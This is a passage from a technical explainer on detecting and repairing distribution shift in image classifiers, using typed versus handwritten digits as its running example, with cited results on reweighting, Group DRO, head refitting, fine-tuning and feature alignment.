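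Results on medical images suggest that tests on a classifier's outputs fairly often miss a shift in the mix of subpopulations. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, changed the share of women among chest X-ray patients. Tests on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected fewer than 5% of these shifts, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. When the mix of scanners changed in a set of 250 breast examinations, tests on outputs detected 25% of the shifts. Tests on features detected at least 80%, unless the features came from a network with random weights.

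Tests on features from the pneumonia classifier missed many of the milder changes in the share of women. Tests on features from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. A self-supervised network trained only on ordinary photographs worked well, so a developer can use an existing one. Tests on the classifier's outputs were best at detecting changes in how common a disease was, so Roschewitz and colleagues combine both kinds of test.

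The likely reason is the loss of information described earlier. Missing a change in the share of women may be harmless if the classifier works equally well for everyone. But at z, a test on the 84 frozen features would detect no shift even though the classifier got 60% of the typed images wrong. The office should also run the test on pixels or on features from a general-purpose network.

### Identifying the kind of shift

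A change in the images needs a different correction from a change in how often each digit occurs, so it helps to know which has happened. To examine this, Maia Polo and colleagues mixed MNIST and USPS digits in 12 separate sets of 3,100 images, at 16 by 16 pixels, raising the USPS share in equal steps from 0% to 50%. The first set was the reference for the others.

They measured each change by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, they trained a classifier to tell which set an example came from, converted its probabilities into density ratios, and averaged the logarithms of those ratios over the new examples. The divergences for conditional distributions follow by subtraction, because

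KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x) = KL(y) + KL(x | y)

| Distribution | Change detected | Labels needed for the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Images and labels together, p(x, y) | Yes | Yes |
| Images, p(x) | Yes | No |
| Images of each digit, p(x ∣ y) | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency of each digit, p(y) | No | Yes |
| Label given the image, p(y ∣ x) | No | Yes |

Without labels, the office could run only the test of p(x). It would learn that the images had changed but not whether p(y | x) had stayed the same, which weighting the training images requires. Maia Polo and colleagues then trained a weighted logistic regression on MNIST, and it predicted the mixed sets better than the unweighted version.

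The framework also assumes that the two distributions overlap. Typed and handwritten digits hardly overlap, so the true divergence between them would be enormous or infinite, whatever the classifier estimated. The finding about p(y | x) applies to pixels. The same test on frozen features might well detect a change, since one feature vector can correspond to different digits in the two populations.

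Roschewitz and colleagues have a method that needs no labels for the new images. It separates covariate shift from label shift, which they call prevalence shift:

1. Test the classifier's outputs and the self-supervised features for any shift.
2. If there is one, estimate the new share of each class from the outputs, and resample the reference images to match.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, only the class shares changed.
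4. If it remains, there is covariate shift. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, the class shares changed as well.

They repeated each test 200 times on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The table gives average rates of correct identification.

| Kind of shift | Images in the new set | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Class shares only | 500 | 85% |
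| Class shares only | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source of images only | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 85% |

The last average covers a wide range, from 75% in one collection of chest X-rays to 100% for the retina.

This method could fail on typed digits at the second step, which relies on the outputs of a classifier that may be failing. If a handwriting classifier labels many typed 7s as 1s, the estimated share of 1s goes up. Resampling the reference images to match that estimate may then remove the difference in outputs, and the method would wrongly report that the digits' frequencies had changed too. This was probably less of a problem on the mammograms, where a change of scanner often had little visible effect on the outputs.

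### Whether a detected shift does harm

With enough images, a statistical test will detect even a trivial difference, as happened with MNIST's own training and test sets. The p-value measures the evidence for a difference, not the number of errors that difference causes.

*Failing Loudly* proposes a way to check whether a shift harms accuracy, using only a few labels. The developer trains a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, using half of each set, and tests it on the other half. If it does better than chance (for example, at least 59 correct out of 100), the two sets differ. The developer then asks a person to label the images that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new, and measures the original classifier's accuracy on them. In the office's case, these would mostly be typed digits, so the check would directly measure how well the original classifier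 reads type.

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, trained a network to recognise melanoma on a collection of mostly light-skinned patients, then tested new images one at a time. They flagged an image if the 64 main directions of variation in the training features could not reconstruct its features well, and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images would pass. In a small sample of 100 images of dark skin from another archive, they flagged 37.

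The network's accuracy was 84.8% on familiar test images, 64.0% on all 100 new images and 81.0% on the 63 new images that were not flagged. It must therefore have been right on only 13 of the 37 flagged images, or 35%. In this case, the flagged images accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, although 37 images are too few for a precise figure, and the archive differed from the training collection in more than skin tone.

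Attia and Mukherjee argue that it is unfair to judge a model's quality by its errors on images very unlike its training data. Separating these errors from the model's other errors may help a developer find the cause, but both kinds give the patient a wrong diagnosis.

The office can quickly check whether the classifier works on typed digits by labelling 50 of them by hand and comparing its answers. A classifier with 99% accuracy should get 49 or 50 right. If its accuracy on typed digits were 32%, as in the earlier test on font digits, it would get about 16.

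## Repairs to the weights, the head and the features

A developer whose classifier fails on typed digits can reweight the training images or change the network's stored averages, its head or the whole feature extractor. These repairs differ in what they require from the typed population and in which of the three causes of error they can address.

| Repair | Typed images needed | What it can address |
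|---|---|---|
| Weights from the density ratio | Unlabelled, plus labelled training images that resemble them | The balance between populations that share a head |
| Training for the worst group | Labelled, with the rendering marked | A head never fitted to type; the balance between populations |
| New normalisation statistics | Unlabelled | Features that type merely shifts or rescales |
| Refitting the head | A few hundred labelled | A head never fitted to type; with two heads, populations that need different ones |
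| Fine-tuning the extractor | Labelled, preferably many | All three causes |
| Aligning the features | Many unlabelled | A head never fitted to type, without a guarantee |

### Weighting the training images

Shimodaira's correction weights each training image by the density ratio, which the developer has to estimate. In *Bias Reduction via End-to-End Shift Learning* (2019), Chen and Gomes trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell training examples from examples in use. Let D(x) be its probability that x comes from the training set. With equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator gives

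D(x) = p_train(x) / (p_train(x) + p_test(x)), so p_test(x) / p_train(x) = (1 − D(x)) / D(x)

An example with D = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 4. Chen and Gomes applied this to bird sightings by volunteers, who mostly report from cities and roadsides, and it improved predictions of where species live. They call the task infeasible without overlap. Overlap is a reasonable assumption for birdwatchers, who sometimes visit deserts, but it doesn't hold between handwriting and a printed font such as Times New Roman.

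Suppose a developer has 10,000 handwritten training images and wants to weight them for typed digits. The discriminator correctly classifies 9,990 of them as handwriting, with D = 0.999, and misclassifies ten as type, with D = 0.001. The ten get weights of 999 and the rest get weights of about 0.001. The effective sample size is about ten, and those ten images are probably all 1s drawn as a bare stroke. *Mandoline* (2021) reports the same problem in a simulation that used weights to estimate an average on new data. When the two sets of examples barely overlapped, the weighted estimate was sometimes worse than no correction.

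With no overlap at all, the weights do nothing. If half of the images in use are typed, the loss that matters is

R = ½ · (loss on handwriting) + ½ · (loss on type)

Every handwritten training image has a density ratio of ½, so the weighted training loss is ½ · (loss on handwriting), and minimising it is the same as ordinary training. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that whenever some of the images in use have no counterpart in training, the weighted loss is lower than the true loss for every classifier, because the missing images contribute nothing to it.

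Their remedy needs a small labelled set from the population in use:

1. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where the training data lie, splits the labelled set into images inside that region and images outside it.
2. The images inside it serve to estimate weights for the training data.
3. The images outside it join the training set directly.

In a small test with points in four squares, the training data covered only two squares and the labelled set had one point in each. Ordinary weighting worked for one arrangement of the classes and failed completely for another, while the new method worked for both.

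For digits, the method amounts to adding labelled typed images to the training set. If 50 of 100 labelled images from the forms are typed, those 50 count for half of the loss. Each typed image then counts 1,200 times as much as one of the 60,000 handwritten images, and a large network could memorise all 50.

### Why the weights fade

Even with enough overlap, weights may have little lasting effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs early in training, but had no clear relation to that number after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on the label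 of a test image 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

The weights matter only while the network has to choose which images to get wrong. Once it classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger. Let z be the margin, which is how far the score of the correct label exceeds that of the wrong one. For large z, the cross-entropy is close to e^(−z), and a weight w changes it to

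w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

A weight of 50 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by log 50, or about 3.9, which is large when margins are around 5 but very small when they have grown to 500. In the limit, a linear classifier approaches the boundary that leaves the largest gap between the classes, which depends on where the training images lie but not on how they are weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analysed this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

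Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the exponential tail of the cross-entropy. They replace it with a loss that falls like 1/z for large margins z. Multiplying this loss by a weight w is the same as dividing the margin by w, and the effect doesn't shrink as margins grow. If two images share a fixed total margin, minimising w₁/z₁ + w₂/z₂ gives them margins in proportion to √w₁ and √w₂. An image with a weight of 50 therefore gets about seven times the margin of an image with a weight of 1, however long training lasts.

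They trained networks to 100% training accuracy on an imbalanced set of cat and dog images and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. When the images were weighted, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy. Raising the weights to a power above 1 helped further. But discarding images from the larger groups and training with ordinary cross-entropy was also a strong baseline. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that discarding images had a lasting effect where weighting them did not.

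Zhai, Dan and colleagues later reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), which covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training. For linear models with more parameters than training examples, they proved that every such method with squared loss ends at the same solution as ordinary training if it fits the data perfectly. This happens because each update is a combination of the training images, and only one combination of linearly independent images fits all the labels. They demonstrated this on six MNIST images, five 0s and a 1, and extended the result to very wide networks.

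The two papers are compatible, since Zhai and colleagues name new loss functions as a possible solution. Stopping training early or penalizing large network weights also preserves some of the effect of the example weights. But Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty makes little difference if it is too weak to clearly worsen the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton ask how a developer should choose the penalty's strength, since it in effect determines how much the example weights count.

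These results are less worrying for a linear head on frozen features. A head with 850 parameters usually can't fit tens of thousands of mixed images perfectly, so it fits some at the expense of others, and weights can change which ones it fits better.

### Training for the worst group

A developer who doesn't know the share of typed digits in use can minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

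minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Sagawa and colleagues introduced the usual method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), in 2019. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(ν · loss on group g), where ν is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
2. Update the network on the weighted average of the group losses.

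If both weights are 0.5, ν is 1, and the losses are 0.1 on handwriting and 2.1 on type, the weight on type becomes e² times the weight on handwriting, or 0.88 of the total. In practice ν is much smaller, so the weights change gradually. In the straight-line example, the method would arrive at the constant 7/3, with an error of 0.356 on both populations, whatever their shares in training.

The method needs labelled images from every group, with the group marked. To guard against false cues, the groups should be combinations of digit and rendering, which makes 20 groups. Some may be tiny if most of the typed digits are 7s. Regularisation matters here too, because a network that has memorised its training images has a loss near zero on every group, so the training losses can't be used to predict which group will do worst in use. Zhai and colleagues note that, without regularisation, accuracy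 eventually drops to the level of ordinary training. When the loss is convex, as it is for a linear head, the method provably reaches the lowest worst-group training loss if ν is small enough.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* compares several methods on data where background, colour or sex is a false cue. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

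| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8% / 0.0% | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% |
| Equal total weight for each group | 72.2% / 66.0% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 72.3% / 68.6% | 91.8% / 90.6% | 92.1% / 87.2% |
| CORAL, which aligns features | 71.8% / 69.5% | 90.3% / 79.8% | 93.8% / 76.9% |
| LISA, which blends pairs of images | 74.0% / 73.3% | 91.8% / 89.2% | 92.4% / 89.3% |

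Fixed equal weights gave most of the improvement, and Group DRO added only 2.6 to 3.9 points. The effect of the weights did not fade here, presumably because training stopped early enough or was regularised enough. On Waterbirds, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 5.2 points.

LISA, the method the paper proposes, blends either two images with the same label from different groups or two images with different labels from the same group, and blends their labels in the same proportion. For digits, the first kind of blending would mix a typed 7 with a handwritten 7, so that whether a digit is typed or handwritten is of little use in predicting its label. Teney and colleagues, whose work on resampling came up earlier, argue that part of the benefit of such methods comes from the choice of pairs rather than the blending.

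### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

One repair for networks with batch normalisation needs no labels or further training. The developer runs the network on typed images, computes each unit's mean and variance, and uses these in place of the values stored during training. Li and colleagues proposed this method, called adaptive batch normalisation, in 2016.

In the earlier example, a unit had a mean of 1 on handwriting and 5 on type. Normalising its values on type with statistics from typed images gives them a mean of 0, the same as handwriting had in training. Like ShiftMatch, this repair needs a batch from one population, so the office has to separate the typed images first. It does not apply to most vision transformers, which have no batch statistics.

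The method also assumes that the labels have about the same proportions as in training. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for a 7 and 0 for every other digit:

| Share of 7s in the batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value for a 7 | Normalised value for other digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 70% | 7 | 4.58 | 0.65 | −1.53 |

If 70% of the typed digits are 7s, the new statistics remove much of the evidence for a 7.

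In 2020, Schneider and colleagues measured the gain on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. New statistics lowered a ResNet-50's corruption error, a score relative to AlexNet's errors, from 76.7% to 62.2%. When they had few new images, they used a weighted average of the old and new statistics, and even one image helped a little. Blur and noise are favourable cases because they change a unit's typical response much as in the example. A new mean and variance can't add a missing feature or make a typed 7 look different from a typed 1.

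Aljundi and Tuytelaars (2016), in *Lightweight Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Convolutional Filter Reconstruction*, repair the first layer differently. They found that some of AlexNet's first-layer filters responded very similarly to two sets of images, while others responded very differently. Their method uses the outputs of the less affected filters to predict what the badly affected ones would have output under the training conditions. It fits these predictions on the original images and needs only a few unlabelled new images to identify the affected filters. They report better accuracy on several data sets, including one based on MNIST. With typed digits, the shift might affect filters that respond to soft edges but not those that respond to broad strokes, although nobody seems to have checked.

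### Refitting the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed the simplest repair that uses labels in 2022, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the extractor and discard the head.
3. Fit a new head by regularised logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers from each group, preferably images that the extractor has not seen.

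On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to about 93%, and on CelebA from about 47% to about 88%. These results are close to those of Group DRO, which retrains the whole network. The extractor had evidently learned to represent both the birds and the backgrounds, and the original head had given the backgrounds too much weight.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 63.7% in the table above, about 75% here and 79.4% in Uselis and Oh's experiments. The final accuracies are therefore easier to compare than the gains.

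Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They took features from ordinary training and refitted the linear head with labels from the new population. This did much better than existing methods for unfamiliar data, so they think the main difficulty is finding the right head without those labels rather than learning features. They also conclude that refitting the head with a small amount of labelled data from the new population is enough to get excellent accuracy.

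Refitting the head will probably help less on typed digits. The Waterbirds and CelebA extractors were pretrained on ImageNet, and their training sets contained every group, though some were rare. Training an extractor from scratch on MNIST never rewards it for representing serifs. On BREEDS, where the new subtypes were absent from training, refitted heads recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A 2022 follow-up study by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the architecture and pretraining greatly affect how well a refitted head can perform.

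Terekhov (2025), in *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks*, found a related problem when training an extractor on the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and reusing it for 5 to 9. After ordinary training, the feature vectors lay close to a space of only a few dimensions, which was enough for the original digits but held little information about the new ones. Terekhov therefore added two terms to the training loss. One pushes the feature vectors of different images towards right angles to each other. The other rewards features from which a second network can reconstruct the image, which requires details that predicting the label does not. A developer who expects to reuse an extractor could add the same terms.

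### Fine-tuning the extractor

If the features are inadequate, the developer has to change them. Fine-tuning continues training the whole network on labelled images from the new task, usually with small steps. It can recover information that a frozen extractor discards, because it can change how the network computes features from the pixels.

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) by comparing fine-tuning with training only a new head, across ten pairs of populations. Fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on the population used for fine-tuning, but 7% less accurate on the shifted one.

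Their explanation uses a network with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B computes the features and v is the head. For the squared loss, one training step on an image x with label y changes B by

step size × 2(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

If a new image x′ is orthogonal to every training image x, then xᵀx′ is zero, so the features Bx′ never change. The features of the training images do change, and the head adjusts to them. The head therefore ends up suited to the training images' new features but not to the unchanged features of x′.

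The size of the change depends on the error, y − vᵀBx. A new head starts with random numbers, so its first errors are large and alter B a lot. Kumar and colleagues therefore use two steps:

1. Freeze the extractor and fit the head.
2. Fine-tune the whole network from there.

Training a new head before fine-tuning the whole network changes the features less, because the errors are already small when fine-tuning begins. On average, this two-step method was 1% more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the familiar population and 10% more accurate on the shifted one. The advantage depends on having good pretrained features and a substantial shift. On CIFAR-10.1, which was collected in nearly the same way as the original dataset, ordinary fine-tuning did better than training only a new head.

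If the office fine-tunes only on typed digits, the model may become less accurate on handwritten ones, which are then the unseen population. If it fine-tunes on both, the main risk is poor accuracy on styles that appear in neither set, such as digits from a dot-matrix printer.

Terekhov also fits the head first and then trains all the layers, and analyses both stages. The setting is a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one of K labels for each image and finds out only whether it was right. With frozen features, the bound on the total reward lost over T images contains the term

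ε₀ · √d · K · T

where d is the number of features and ε₀ measures how badly the best head on those features fits. The term grows in proportion to T, so the guaranteed average loss per image never falls to zero, however many images the learner sees. Training the extractor as well removes this term, provided that the pretrained weights start close enough to good ones and the loss is convex around them. In Terekhov's experiments, unfreezing the extractor significantly improved the results. The thesis changes the classes and not the rendering, but the limit applies to any frozen extractor that no linear head fits well.

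Large pretrained models have the same trade-off. In 2021, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged each weight with its value before fine-tuning. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the averaged model was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose. Averaging probably preserves some of the features that fine-tuning distorts.

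The 2026 comparisons by Odonnat and colleagues suggest that a developer with enough labels to fine-tune a vision transformer does not need to search for a better layer for the head. If labels are few and the model is frozen, the search may add a point or two.

### Aligning the two sets of features

Without labels for the typed digits, a developer can still try to make the head receive the same features for typed and handwritten digits. This makes sense if type is a distortion of the same underlying digits. Lemberger and Panico call this "subspace mapping", where two populations contain the same objects but an unknown change of coordinates relates their features.

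The adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues trains the extractor φ and the head W against a discriminator D, which tries to tell from φ(x) whether an image is typed:

minimise over φ and W, maximise over D: (loss of W on labelled handwriting) − λ · (loss of D at telling type from handwriting)

In each step, D learns to separate the two populations, and φ changes so that W does better and D does worse. The constant λ sets the balance between these two goals. Chen and Gomes instead need their discriminator to separate the populations as well as possible, because they use it to calculate weights.

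On the digit pairs described earlier, this helped networks trained on font digits a lot when they were tested on MNIST, but networks trained on MNIST still misclassified more than half of the font digits.

*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, des Combes and colleagues, 2019) raises the main objection, that identical feature distributions do not imply that the right classes coincide. Suppose the extractor places typed 7s where handwritten 1s lie, and typed 1s where handwritten 7s lie. The discriminator can't distinguish type from handwriting, and the head makes no mistakes on handwriting but misclassifies every typed 1 and 7. The paper constructs a case, much like the earlier one with points in a square, in which the classifier gets *every* new example wrong. The objective doesn't penalise such errors, because it contains no labels for typed digits.

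Alignment also has to fail when the label proportions differ enough. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both populations, the head outputs "7" equally often in both. Suppose 10% of the handwritten digits and 70% of the typed ones are 7s. A head that makes no mistakes on handwriting then outputs "7" for 10% of the typed digits, and so misses at least 60 of the 70 percentage points of 7s. More generally,

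(error on handwriting) + (error on type) ≥ 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind that also covers imperfect alignment. In their experiments with MNIST, USPS and house numbers, accuracy on the new digits rose at first, then gradually fell. A developer without typed labels can't tell when to stop training or which λ to choose.

CORAL matches the covariances of the features without using an adversary. In the table above, it did about as well as Group DRO on coloured MNIST but was over 10 points behind on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. Where labels exist, using them directly is generally better.

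### A procedure for the digit case

A few hundred labelled typed digits are enough to choose between most of these repairs. The office can make 400 images with known labels by typing all ten digits in 40 fonts, then printing and scanning them like the real forms.

1. **Split the images by font.** Use 20 fonts for fitting and 20 for testing. Digits from one font resemble each other, so a random split of the images would make the test too easy. With 200 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, or somewhat more because of the same resemblance.
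2. **Rule out framing and shading.** Crop typed and handwritten digits in the same way, convert both to black and white, and test the existing classifier again. If it now reads type well, the extractor and the head can stay as they are.
3. **Refit one head for both populations.** Keep the extractor frozen, give typed and handwritten images equal total weight, and use a penalty on large weights. Test the new head on both populations. If it does well on both, the old head was at fault.
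4. **Fit a head to typed digits alone.** If this is clearly better on type than the shared head, keep two heads and train a small classifier on the pixels to decide which one to use. The features may not contain enough information for that decision.
5. **Check whether more labels would help.** Fit the typed head on 5, 10 and then 20 fonts. If accuracy on the test fonts is still rising, add fonts before blaming the extractor. Try a nearest-neighbour rule on the same features too, in case the information is there but a linear head can't use it.
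6. **If accuracy stays low with ample labels, change the features.** Networks trained on font digits reach about 99%, so a typed head that levels off at 85% is missing something the pixels contain. The cheapest change is to try an extractor pretrained on varied web images and refit its head. If that isn't enough, fine-tune the extractor on typed and handwritten digits together, starting from the refitted head, and test both populations again.

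An office that can't label this many images could try recomputing the normalisation statistics on a batch of typed digits, and then try alignment. It should still label about 50 typed digits to check the result, because either method can lower accuracy without any visible sign.
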